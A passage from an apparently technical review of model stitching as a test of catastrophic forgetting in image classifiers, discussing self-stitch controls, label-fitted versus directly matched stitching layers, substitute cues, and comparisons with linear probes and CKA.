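| 14 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| 18 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| 22 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 |

When the models are stitched after layer 22, the hybrid with SigLIP2's early layers scores 72.2%, which is 25.5 points above DINOv2 with a plain classifier. But DINOv2 stitched to itself gains 23.2 of those points. The remaining 2.3 points correspond to about 37 of the 1,612 test images. The hybrids beat both self-stitches at all four depths, so the second model probably contributes something, though much less than it appears to when the baseline is a plain classifier.

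The extra layer can also hurt performance: each model scores lower when joined to itself after layer 6 than it did with a plain classifier. Without this self-stitch, a researcher might blame a hybrid's low score at that depth on incompatible networks, when it is partly due to difficulty fitting the extra layer.

A forgetting study stitches both the old network and the updated network to themselves. Stitching the old network to itself gives $a_{\text{old}}$, the upper limit in the formula for net retention. With direct matching, this limit is the old network's ordinary accuracy, because the best map from the old activations to themselves leaves them unchanged. With task-loss matching, the stitching layer may raise the score above that accuracy, in which case the higher score should be the limit.

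A different check stitches the updated network to itself, still with the Task A head. If the stitching layer is fitted with Task A labels, it might restore much of the lost accuracy without any of the old late layers. The ordinary hybrid's success would then not show that those layers were necessary. This check also requires labels, because fitting the stitching layer to match the updated network's own activations would again change nothing.

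Running these controls at one depth is not enough, because the layer's contribution ranges from negative to more than 20 points in Mai and colleagues' results. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a physics study of networks that classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions), joins two six-block networks in both directions and each network to itself, at five depths and with five random seeds. It leaves out the cut after the sixth block, where the receiver has no self-attention blocks left and the score used to decide when to stop fitting would miss the damage.

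### The closest tests so far

No stitching study of forgetting appears to have used a sender trained only on Task B. In all of Chaudhury's controls, the early layers come from a network that once learned Task A.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar comparison with linear probes in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They trained one network on a sequence of 19 tasks, each with five classes from MiniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. They then fitted a probe for the omitted task to each network and compared the probes' accuracies.

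They repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Just after learning a task, the full network scored between 11.9 and 23.4 percentage points higher on it than the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the gap had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. Nearly everything in the final features that was useful for an old task could therefore have come from the other tasks.

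These results change how one should read the gap between probes and ordinary accuracy. Davari and colleagues had taken strong probe results as a sign that the features lose little information about old tasks. Hess and colleagues instead divide the loss by what the network gained when it learned the task:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}.$$

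For the sixth task, the raw drop was smaller in the features than in the network's own answers. But the features had gained less from training on that task, because the first five tasks had already taught the network much of what the sixth required. By the relative measure, both lost nearly everything they had gained. The same general learning helped with a task outside the sequence, where a probe eventually scored 24.9 points higher than it had on an untrained network.

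These figures can't directly replace a stitching control. The probes tested only the last feature layer and used a new classifier instead of the old late layers. The network also trained on 18 other tasks from the same collection in place of the omitted one, whereas a two-task experiment has only Task B. Training on Task B alone might teach the network less of what Task A needs, so more of the recovery could come from real retention.

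In the comparison, among the networks trained with replay, MAS or LwF to protect old knowledge, only the LwF network clearly kept information specific to the sixth task. This fits Filus and colleagues' finding that a linear translation fully restored the old accuracy only after training with LwF.

Another result from Filus and colleagues shows why a baseline is needed. They class a feature as lost only if translation does not reactivate it and a classifier trained to predict it from the updated activations has an F1 score of exactly zero. (F1 is high only when a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) They found no lost features, but even random guessing usually gives an F1 above zero. Features from a network that had never learned the old task would probably not count as lost either. They acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean a feature is only marginally recoverable,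 and they also report average scores, which are more informative.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data. It measures how similar the activations of ResNet-18 networks after unlearning are to those of a network retrained for reference, at several depths. The clearest structure appeared in the last layer before the classifier, and the paper does not claim an equally strong effect elsewhere. A test of forgetting can also best distinguish memory from general features at that layer.

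## Does a working stitch show that the old information survived?

A sender trained only on Task B shows how much of a hybrid's success comes from general-purpose features, but it doesn't rule out a separate problem with the stitching layer. Fitting that layer may find a way to get right answers out of the receiver without the information its late layers relied on. Researchers would then be wrong to infer, as they usually do when a hybrid works, that the sender still carries that information.

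Suppose that training on trucks and ships erased the feather and fur features the network used to tell birds from cats, but left its early layers responding strongly to open sky. If most of the bird photographs show sky and most of the cat photographs don't, a stitching layer can send the sky signal into the old feather channel. The hybrid will then classify most birds and cats correctly, although the old features are gone.

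### Late layers that fit into early ones

The first evidence of a problem came from an attempt to extend the method. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 10 to 18 layers each, and stitched all 256 ordered pairings of sender and receiver. Bansal and colleagues had joined networks only at matching depths, but Hernandez and colleagues joined every residual block of the sender to every block of the receiver. Where the two blocks' feature grids differed in size, the stitching layer also resized the features.

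With stitching layers fitted on labels, each layer of the sender suited nearly every layer of the receiver up to about the same relative depth. The researchers had expected it to suit only one or two layers near that depth. Even when the output of a block near the end of one network was fed into another network near its beginning, the hybrid still classified about 90% of the images correctly.

This is odd because an early layer normally receives a detailed map of edges and colours, while a late layer is thought to have discarded much of that detail. Networks may preserve more detail than people assume. Or the detail may not matter, because the sender's late layers have nearly determined the class and the stitching layer only has to pass it on. Hernandez and colleagues also suggested the "hacking hypothesis", that the stitching layer produces an unrealistic pattern which the receiver happens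 to classify as required.

To test that hypothesis, they fitted a second set of stitching layers to imitate the receiver's usual activations, then measured how far each set's outputs were from those activations. If the label-trained layers were hacking the receiver, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude farther away than the second set's. They were usually farther away, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

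A control that used senders with random weights was more informative. Accuracy was low except at shallow cuts, so the stitching layers could not classify the photographs by themselves. They had to rely on distinctions that the trained sender had already made. The experiment could not show whether the receiver normally uses those distinctions.

### A digit classifier that sorts colours

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, studied that question with images in which they controlled every cue. They placed handwritten digits from the MNIST collection on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name digits whose background colour was random, so only shape identified the digit. Another learned from patches of colour with no digit, so it could learn only colour.

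They then joined the two networks and trained the stitching layer on labelled images in which each digit always had its own colour, such as red behind every 0. The digit network alone scored 97.8% on images of this kind. When the colour network supplied the layers before the first residual block, the hybrid scored 99.9%. On the usual reading, this means the colour network must carry the information about shape that the digit network needs.

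These images contained digits, so the colour network might have passed on some information about their shapes. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a version without digits. The receiver was a network trained on greyscale digits, and they fitted and scored the stitching layer on plain colour patches, with a number standing for each colour. The hybrid scored 100% at every cut, although the images contained no digit shapes for its early layers to pass on.

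Next, they used no sender. They drew a random centre for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, sampled noise around each centre to use as activations, and fed these through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. That network classifies 76.1% of real photographs correctly. The table shows how often the hybrid gave the assigned label for new samples of the noise.

| Cut before | Accuracy on clustered noise |
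|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% |
| Block 4 | 100% |
| Block 5 | 100% |
| Final layer | 100% |

The hybrid mostly failed at the two earliest cuts, though guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. Smith and colleagues trained for only 20 passes through the data and tuned nothing. They suspect longer training might have made some earlier cuts work too.

They also found that a stitching layer can reassign classes. They cut a network trained on greyscale digits, joined it back to itself, and fitted the stitching layer on labels shifted by one, so that the right answer for an image of a 7 was "8". The hybrid learned the shifted labels almost perfectly at later cuts and less well at early ones. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, and the stitching layer had mapped the representations of 7s to those of 8s.

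Some pairs of networks did not stitch together well. One ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs with their textures replaced, which pushes a network to rely on shape. When it was the sender to the ordinary ImageNet network, the stitched pair reached at most 49.2% accuracy. The sender was right only 56% of the time on its own texture-replaced images, and Smith and colleagues suspect that its activations did not separate the classes well enough.

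### Why separate clusters are enough

They attribute all these results to the sender's activations forming well-separated clusters, one for each class. The stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class, whatever the clusters were based on.

A little algebra shows how easy this can be at a late cut. Let $m_k$ be the average activation for class $k$ in the sender, and let $t_k$ be any activation that the receiver classifies as $k$. Put the averages in the rows of a matrix $M$ and the targets in the rows of $T$. The stitching layer needs a matrix $W$ with

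$$MW = T.$$

If no row of $M$ is a linear combination of the others, $W = M^{+}T$ solves $MW = T$ exactly for any targets $T$. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features just before its final layer, so 1,000 randomly drawn averages will almost certainly meet this condition. A solution then exists for the correct labels, shifted labels and any other assignment of clusters to classes.

Earlier in the network, the stitching layer must apply the same $W$ at every position in the image. Before the first block of a standard ResNet-50, there are only 64 channels and more than 3,000 positions, so the algebra no longer guarantees a solution. This may partly explain why the noise failed at the early cuts.

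To test the explanation, Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each centre. In a digit network cut before the third block, doubling the radius of the clusters lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. The change is in the expected direction but small, and most of the clusters presumably remained separable.

They also tried to limit the stitching layer by penalising large weights. They joined a network trained to name background colours to one trained to name digits, and compared this mismatched hybrid with the colour network joined to itself. With a light penalty, the mismatched hybrid was still at least 99.9% accurate at every cut. A penalty ten times as strong made both hybrids less accurate, and the mismatched one scored higher at four of the six cuts. Restricting the size of the weights therefore did not separate false matches from true ones.

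The same algebra weakens one of the supposed advantages of stitching over a linear probe. The old head stays unchanged, which should stop the hybrid from relearning Task A. But suppose that the cut comes just before the head, and the head turns features $h$ into class scores $hV + d$. With a stitching layer in front, the scores are

$$(hW + b)V + d = h(WV) + (bV + d).$$

If there are at least as many features as classes and the columns of $V$ are linearly independent, $W$ and $b$ can be chosen to make $WV$ any matrix of the right size and $bV + d$ any offset. The stitching layer and the old head can then together form any linear classifier, so fitting them on Task A labels amounts to training a linear probe. At earlier cuts, the fixed late layers restrict the result more, but the noise experiment shows that labels can still influence it strongly. Smith and colleagues describe the stitching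 layer and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe".

The experiments also cast doubt on whether a recovery rate above 100%, where the hybrid beats its receiver, shows that the sender has better features. With the colour network as sender, the hybrid beat the digit network alone. When Smith and colleagues swapped the roles, the hybrid scored 98.5%, and the colour network alone had scored 68.6%. If beating the receiver meant that the sender had better features, each network would have better features than the other. Joining the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, even though no other network was involved.

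### What a success does establish

Despite the noise result, a stitch cannot succeed with just any early layers in a study of forgetting. Such a study scores the hybrid on new Task A photographs with their real labels, so the hybrid can do well only if the updated early layers respond differently to birds than to cats in photographs that were not used to fit the stitch. In the noise and colour-patch experiments, by contrast, the labels described the sender's inputs and had nothing to do with the receiver's original task, which Smith and colleagues note is a departure from the usual procedure.

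Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise. For a given family of stitching layers, they compare the cross-entropy of the best hybrid with that of the intact receiver:

$$\text{gap} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \min_{T}\, \text{CE}_{\text{hybrid}}(T) - \text{CE}_{\text{old}}\Bigr).$$

They prove that this gap equals the information about the labels that is in the old activations but not in the updated ones, counting only information the old late layers can use, either directly or through a stitching layer from that family. If the gap is zero, the updated activations lack no information that the old late layers could have used to predict the labels.

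Showing that two sets of activations are equivalent would also require a successful stitch in the other direction. One direction is enough to test for forgetting, because the question is whether the updated network still has the information the old one had, even if it has also gained some.

The gap concerns only the labels, so the formula treats sky and feathers as interchangeable if they predict "bird" equally well. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. The hybrids often kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy even when a fitted map could not closely reproduce the receiver's activations from the sender's. When the map reproduced the activations almost perfectly, the hybrid nearly always worked.

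They also show that a finer task is a stricter test. If two sets of activations are equivalent for distinguishing 100 classes, they are equivalent for any coarser grouping of those classes, but the reverse need not hold. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, scores for 20 broad groups were, with rare exceptions, at least as high as those for the 100 classes. A sky background might be enough to tell birds from cats, but not to tell apart 50 kinds of animal and object. A hybrid that succeeds on a 50-class Task A is therefore less likely to depend on a substitute cue than one that succeeds on a two-class task.

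### Activations the receiver never normally sees

Even when the stitched network predicts the right labels, a stitching layer trained on labels may be using the receiver abnormally. Balogh and Jelasity checked for this with a test that any similarity measure should pass. Within one network, they stitched each block in turn to the layers that follow a given block, and compared the accuracies. The given block itself should be the most accurate sender, because the stitching layer then only has to copy its input.

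They ran the test on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They also tried to match the corresponding blocks of separately trained networks. The table shows how often each fitting method picked the right block.

| Networks | Guessing | Task-loss matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Same transformer | 8.3% | 24.2% | 100% |
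| Two ResNet-18s | 12.5% | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Two transformers | 8.3% | 10.0% | 11.9% |

When the stitching layers were trained on labels, the method found the right block in only 51 of 80 cases in the ResNets and 29 of 120 in the transformers, even within a single network. Balogh and Jelasity had started every fit from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test perfectly, so this training must have moved the stitching layers away from it.

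The percentages may overstate the problem. When many hybrids score almost the same, tiny differences decide which ranks first, so the right block could miss first place by a fraction of a point. A more serious problem is that very distant blocks scored as well as the right one. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitching layers were producing activations unlike any the receiver gets in normal use, and they built a detector to check.

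For each block, they trained a separate network that takes the receiver's own activations at that point as its input and classifies the image they came from. It gives each set of activations $a$ an energy,

$$E(a) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j(a)},$$

where $z_j(a)$ is its score for class $j$. One confident score makes the energy very low. If one of ten scores is 26 and the rest are near zero, the energy is about −26. If all ten are 2, it is about −4.3.

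They then trained the detector further on normal and abnormal activations. The normal ones came from CIFAR-like images, and training pushed their energy below −25. The abnormal ones came from a large collection of unrelated images passed through the same receiver, and training pushed their energy above −7. Finally, they ran the stitched activations through the detector and calculated how often a randomly chosen stitched activation had a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A result of 0.5 means the detector can't tell the two apart, and 1 means it always can.

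With task-loss matching, most results were close to 1, including many where the hybrid's accuracy was excellent. The main exceptions were early blocks joined to themselves or to the corresponding block of another network. Some later blocks produced abnormal activations even when joined to themselves, although the fit had started from an exact copy. With direct matching, the hybrids that scored well also had normal-looking activations.

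The detector measures how reliably one can distinguish the two sets of activations, not how far apart they are, so a slight but consistent shift could also give a result near 1. Still, the finding supports the hacking hypothesis much better than the distances Hernandez and colleagues had measured.

The same thing could happen between an old network and its update. Even if Task B had left the later blocks unchanged, a stitching layer trained on labels might feed them activations they never received during Task A. A high score would therefore not show whether the old computation was running as before. A researcher could check for this by training a detector on the old network's Task A activations and applying it to the hybrid, but this requires training a full network for every cut point.

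### Fitting without labels

Direct matching is the obvious remedy, because it fits the stitch to activations that the receiver actually produced instead of to the right answers. Balogh and Jelasity recommend it, and their test of it is relevant to forgetting because they deliberately removed information from a layer. They compressed the layer's activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and measured the damage with a linear probe. The accuracy of directly matched hybrids followed the probe closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 across two architectures and three image collections. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put every case in the same order.

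Mai and colleagues also trained a stitch to match features at the end of the receiver instead of at the cut point, again without labels. The stitched activations at the join stayed about as close to the receiver's own as they did when matched there directly. So training through the frozen late layers doesn't in itself push the activations far from the receiver's usual ones.

But leaving out the labels does not remove the problem of substitute cues. Consider equal numbers of bird and cat photographs, with sky in 90% of the bird pictures and 10% of the cat pictures. The old feather channel gave 1 for a bird and 0 for a cat, and the fur channel gave the reverse. The updated early layers detect only sky, $s$, which is 1 or 0. The least-squares fit is

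$$\text{feathers} \approx 0.1 + 0.8s, \qquad \text{fur} \approx 0.9 - 0.8s.$$

A picture with sky becomes (0.9, 0.1), which the old rule classifies as a bird, and a picture without sky becomes (0.1, 0.9), which it classifies as a cat. The hybrid is right 90% of the time, including on new photographs with the same mixture of backgrounds. Although the fit used no labels, its targets reveal the class. The stitched activations are also so close to the normal ones that a detector might not flag them.

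Athanasiadis and colleagues found this effect in real networks. They added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs, with a pattern for each class, and trained a sender on the altered photographs. The sender relied on the pixels so heavily that it did little better than guessing on ordinary photographs. The receiver had learned from ordinary photographs and did about equally well with or without the pixels.

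They fitted and tested the stitching layer on photographs with the pixels, so that both networks had the cue they needed. They then compared the hybrid's class probabilities $q$ with the receiver's own probabilities $p$ for each image, using the score

$$\frac{p \cdot q}{\max(p \cdot p,\ q \cdot q)},$$

which is 1 when the two agree completely. At deep cuts, the agreement was high with every fitting method, including direct matching. A network that looked at pixels appeared to work like one that looked at animals.

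In another experiment, the sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver CIFAR-10, and the pixels appeared only in the images used to fit and test the stitching layer. To see whether the hybrid used them, Athanasiadis and colleagues reassigned the pixel patterns to different classes in the test images and measured how much the agreement fell. It fell with every fitting method, and most when the pixels were easiest to use. The stitching layer had therefore picked up a cue that neither network had learned to use.

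### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, invariance-aware stitching. An invariance is a difference between inputs that a network ignores. Two networks that rely on the same features should ignore the same differences, and the method builds this requirement into the fitting. It works as follows:

1. Pass a training photograph through the sender's early layers and record the activations at the cut point.
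2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels, over 200 small steps, until the sender's early layers give almost the same activations for it.
3. Repeat this for every training photograph. The result is a set of artificial images that the sender can hardly distinguish from the originals.
4. Fit the stitching layer on the artificial images, so that the hybrid responds to each one as the intact receiver does.
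5. Test the hybrid on ordinary photographs and compare its answers with the receiver's.

In the sky example, the artificial version of a bird photograph needs only enough blue to trigger the sky detector. The old network detects neither feathers nor fur in that image or in the artificial version of a cat photograph. The stitching layer therefore learns to output (0, 0) whether or not there is sky, and the hybrid can't classify real birds and cats. If the updated early layers had kept their feather detector, the artificial bird image would have to contain something that triggers it. The old network would probably respond to that too, and the fit would succeed.

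The target in step 4 has to come from the receiver. If the stitching layer learned from the original photograph's label instead, an artificial image with a little blue in it would still be labeled a bird. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried using labels and got results much like those of ordinary stitching.

With targets from the receiver, the pixel-trained sender's agreement quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. In the second experiment, the hybrids also used the unfamiliar pixels far less, and often almost not at all. Similar patterns appeared in a second convolutional network, two vision transformers and on larger images. In the smallest transformer, the direct-matching version of the test best prevented the use of new cues. It also tended to give lower agreement overall, so no version was best in every respect.

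A low score on this test does not prove that two networks use different features. Two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random initialization scored lower than a network paired with itself. In one large transformer, the version of the test that imitates the receiver's class probabilities failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network. Athanasiadis and colleagues also note that no independent measure exists of what two networks have in common, so they had to judge the method by whether its results made sense.

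No published study appears to have applied the test to forgetting. An updated network starts from the old network's weights, so the two may discard more of the same information than separately trained networks do. But training on Task B could make the early layers discard information that the old network kept but never needed. The score would then fall without any loss that matters for Task A. A useful comparison would be to test an update that caused little forgetting at the same cut.

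A simpler check is to test the hybrid on images where the suspected cue suggests the wrong label. In the sky example, a researcher could score the hybrid separately on birds photographed indoors and cats photographed outdoors. If the hybrid relies on sky, it will get most of them wrong. This check requires no artificial images, but it works only for cues that someone has thought of.

### How the objections apply to forgetting studies

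A per-channel key like Chaudhury's can't send a sky signal into the feather channel, so the recovery after the first stage of the CIFAR-100 network is unlikely to come from this kind of substitution. Filus and colleagues' translation is more vulnerable to it because their full linear map can turn almost any surviving distinction between the old classes into the old features, whether the network learned that distinction from Task A or from later tasks.

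For some purposes it doesn't matter why a hybrid works. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) deals with self-driving systems in which the network that interprets the camera images has been updated but the driving policy has not. Its stitching layer is either a linear map fitted to paired features or a small convolution trained on task labels, with an optional loss term that keeps the output close to the old features. Engineers still have reason to care about substitute cues, since a stitching layer that relies on a coincidence in the anchor examples could fail on roads where the coincidence doesn't hold.

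A successful hybrid also can't show that the updated network itself uses the old features, because the hybrid replaces the updated late layers with the old ones. The updated network's feather detector may be intact even if none of its later layers respond to feathers any more. *Represented but misread* (2026) joins language models from before and after further training, and gives a similar caution. One version's early layers are enough to carry a change in behaviour into the other, but that alone doesn't show that those layers compute the change.

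Direct stitches, such as those of Kalb and Beyerer, avoid the problems caused by fitting because nothing between the two networks can learn the labels, rearrange the clusters or pick up a new cue from the anchor examples. A direct stitch could succeed through sky alone only if training on Task B had itself put the sky signal into the old feather channel, and nothing in that training favored this. A direct stitch that restores Task A is therefore better evidence that the old information survived than a fitted hybrid with an equally good score. However, a direct stitch misses features that the update has rescaled or spread across other channels, as happened after the first stage of Chaudhury's CIFAR-100 network.

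## Does a failed stitch show that the old task is gone?

A stitch succeeds if one map works. A researcher would have to rule out every map that might have worked before concluding from a failed stitch that the old task is gone, and an experiment tries only a few. For example, the transport key regained nothing at the last stage of Chaudhury's CIFAR-100 network, but in other networks of similar design, new classifiers trained on the last features recovered most of an old task.

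### How a stitch can fail while the information remains

The stitching layer may be too simple, for example if it can only rescale channels and the update has moved a feature from one channel to another.

The stitching layer may also be flexible enough but badly fitted, so Csiszárik and colleagues treat a stitched network's accuracy as only a lower bound. Even when they joined pairs of ResNet-20 networks that had both learned CIFAR-10, the worst hybrids, cut after the first convolution, kept about 80% of the receiver's accuracy. In a forgetting study, the same result could be mistaken for the loss of a fifth of the old task.

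Direct matching can also miss details that the later layers need, which is why Athanasiadis and colleagues call it potentially "overly penalizing". Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments support this. Stitching layers that passed activations through only 4, 8 or 16 directions did clearly better when trained on the task than when fitted by least squares. Least squares kept the directions that varied most, which were not always the ones the receiver needed.

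A third possibility is that only a nonlinear map can undo the change in the features. Suppose one updated channel, $x$, is 1 when the animal in a photograph is dark, and another, $y$, is 1 when the background is dark. The old late layers need a channel that is 1 when $x$ and $y$ match and 0 when they differ.

| Updated channels $(x, y)$ | Old channel | Best affine fit | $1 - \lvert x - y\rvert$ |
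|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The affine fit gives the same value for all four kinds of photograph, so the hybrid fails, even though a simple nonlinear formula restores the old channel exactly. If the cut is early, the old late layers still contain nonlinear steps that a stitching layer trained on labels may learn to use, but no such steps remain after a cut just before the head.

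A more powerful stitching layer would avoid this failure, but it would make a control such as the sender trained only on Task B even more necessary.

Finally, the activations may lack information that the weights could still produce, as can happen when the batch-normalisation averages are stale.

A map is certain to fail only if inputs from different classes produce identical activations. Real activations are long lists of continuous numbers, so exact matches are rare. In practice, saying that information is gone means that no map of a certain kind, fitted to a certain amount of data, could recover it.

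### Just before the head, an affine stitch is a linear probe

When the cut comes just before the head, an affine stitching layer trained on labels amounts to a linear probe. As before, let the old head have weights $V$, with one column per class, and offsets $d$. For any probe with weights $P$ and offsets $e$, the stitching layer that gives exactly the same class scores is

$$W = PV^{+}, \qquad b = (e - d)V^{+},$$

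provided that the columns of $V$ are linearly independent.

Training can leave the columns of $V$ summing to zero, which makes them linearly dependent. The only thing the stitch then can't do is add an equal amount to every class score, which would never change the predicted class. Many image networks average each channel over the image before the head. The equivalence still holds for them, because applying the same affine map at every position and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then applying the map.

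An affine layer fitted by direct matching is also a linear probe at this depth, but with a different target. Its solution is $W^{*} = U^{+}O$, where $U$ and $O$ hold the updated and old activations for the anchor examples. Multiplying by the head gives

$$W^{*}V = U^{+}(OV).$$

This is the least-squares fit from the updated features to $OV$, the old network's class scores before the offsets. The stitch is therefore fitted to reproduce the old network's scores for every class, including the wrong ones, although correct classification only requires the right class to score highest. On the anchor examples, the stitch can't achieve a lower classification loss than a fully trained probe, though it may do better on new images if the probe has overfitted.

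A stitch that only scales and offsets each channel is a much stricter test. It turns the head's weights for channel $k$ from $V_k$ into $s_kV_k$, so it can strengthen, weaken or reverse the channel's effect on all the classes, but can't change the ratios between its effects on different classes. If the old head gave a channel no weight, no scale can make that channel affect the decision. With 512 features and 50 classes, a probe has 25,650 adjustable numbers. The per-channel stitch effectively has 562, because it has 512 scales and its offsets only add a constant to each of the 50 class scores.

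A per-channel stitch can therefore fail at the last layer of a network where a linear probe does well. For example, if the fur feature moves from channel 17 to channel 40, the probe gives channel 40 the weight that channel 17 had. Failure of the per-channel stitch is evidence that the features no longer suit the old head, even after rescaling, but it is weak evidence about whether the network can still tell the old classes apart.

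### When is failure good evidence?

Balogh and Jelasity showed how misleading a success under task-loss matching can be, but they think the method can provide evidence that two networks are not functionally similar. This is plausible because the method is so permissive that it can join distant blocks by feeding the receiver abnormal activations. If it still fails at a given cut, the two halves are probably hard to combine. Smith and colleagues are more sceptical. They warn that a stitch may fail only because training did not find a good enough map, and they draw no conclusion from either a success or a failure.

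Neither group tested its view of failures directly, but a difference in their methods may partly explain the disagreement. Smith and colleagues started each stitching layer from random values, while Balogh and Jelasity started from the least-squares solution. Csiszárik and colleagues found that random starts are more likely to get stuck, so a failure from a least-squares start is better evidence that the old task is gone.

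What a failed stitch shows also depends on the depth of the cut. Just before the head, the hybrid's scores depend linearly on $W$ and $b$, so the usual cross-entropy loss is convex and training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If a well-trained affine stitch fails there, that is good evidence that no linear classifier can do the task from those features. At earlier cuts, the signal passes through nonlinear layers after the stitch, so poor local minima are no longer ruled out and Smith and colleagues' warning is most relevant.

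Even a convex problem can give misleading results if training stops too soon or uses unsuitable settings. In Trivedi and Melwani's ten-task experiment, the new head (a "classifier reset") reached 41.5% on the first task, 5.3 percentage points below the 46.8% reached by the linear probe on the last block. They suggest that combining features from all the layers causes interference, but a standard ResNet-18 head receives only the final features. The two tests should have almost the same best solution, so the simpler explanation is that the classifiers were trained differently. The gap therefore appears to be unrelated to forgetting.

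Researchers can check whether the fitting procedure finds a good stitching layer when one exists. They could multiply the old network's activations by a random invertible matrix, then train a randomly initialized stitching layer to undo the change. The inverse matrix would undo it perfectly, so any shortfall comes from the fitting. If this control succeeds and the updated network's stitch fails under the same conditions, poor fitting becomes a less likely explanation for the failure.

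If the hybrid does well on the anchor examples but badly on new images, the stitching layer has overfitted and needs more anchors. If it does badly on both, the stitching layer may be too simple, its training may have stalled, or the information may be missing. Success at a deeper cut would rule out missing information.

### What the other tests measure

Researchers have several other ways to test whether an updated network retains an old task. These methods differ in how much of the network they keep fixed and how much new learning they allow.

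| Test | Kept fixed | Fitted | Data needed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Both networks | Nothing | Task A images | Has the overall arrangement of the activations changed? |
| Freezing layers during the update | Chosen early layers | All other layers | Labelled Task B images | Does Task B need the chosen layers to change? |
| Direct stitch or layer reset | Both halves | Nothing | Labelled Task A images for scoring | Can the old layers work with the updated ones as they are? |
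| Stitch with direct matching | Both halves | Stitching layer | Task A images, with labels only for scoring | Can the old late layers use the updated activations after realignment? |
| Stitch with task-loss matching | Both halves | Stitching layer | Labelled Task A images | Can any map of this kind make the old late layers give the right answers? |
| Linear probe | Updated layers up to the cut | New linear classifier | Labelled Task A images | Can a linear classifier separate the old classes? |
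| Classifier reset | All updated feature layers | New head | Labelled Task A images | Can a new head separate the old classes? |
| Reset and retrain | Updated early layers | Old late layers | Labelled Task A images | Can the late layers learn to use the updated activations? |
| Relearning | Nothing | Whole updated network | Labelled Task A images | How quickly does the old accuracy return? |

Ramasesh and colleagues used most of these tests in their two-task CIFAR-10 study, in which each task had its own head. To compare activations before and after the second task, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two sets of activations for the same images, with each column shifted to average zero, then

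$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale. The early layers scored close to 1, while the late layers changed a lot. Freezing the earliest layers during training on the second task hardly lowered accuracy on that task. This shows that the network could learn the second task without changing those layers, but it doesn't show whether they would have changed if they hadn't been frozen.

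Their reset-and-retrain experiment kept the updated early stages, reset the later stages to their old weights and retrained them on the first task. Retraining only the last few stages restored nearly all the original accuracy. The test avoids many of the false negatives of a fixed stitch because the later stages can adapt to whatever they receive. But they can also learn the task anew, as can Kalb and Beyerer's retrained decoder.

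Ramasesh and colleagues also trained a linear model on activations from throughout each updated network. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on the first task, along with a control that uses activations from an untrained network.

| Network | Before the update | After the update | Linear model on updated activations | Linear model on untrained activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9 | 47.5 | 80.2 | 44.7 |
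| ResNet | 77.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| VGG | 79.7 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 54.3 |

For the ResNet, the linear model recovered 16.7 of the 17.9 points lost. The control shows that a large number of activations is not enough to produce this result, but it doesn't show that the useful features came from the first task. The linear model could also bypass the layers that had changed most. Before the update, it relied mainly on the final layers, and afterwards it gave more weight to earlier ones. A late stitch can't do this, because it receives activations from only one depth.

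### Why two tests can disagree

Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment with linear probes in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They trained one probe on each block before the second task and another afterwards, and called the drop in probe accuracy "representation forgetting". The ResNet's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. The table shows their probe results beside the CKA scores from Ramasesh and colleagues' study.

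| ResNet block | Probe before | Probe after | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

At block 4, a CKA of 0.31 suggests a drastic change, but the probe lost only 1.1 points. These results can both be right because CKA compares the whole arrangement of the activations, and the directions with the most variation dominate the score. A probe needs only enough directions to separate the classes.

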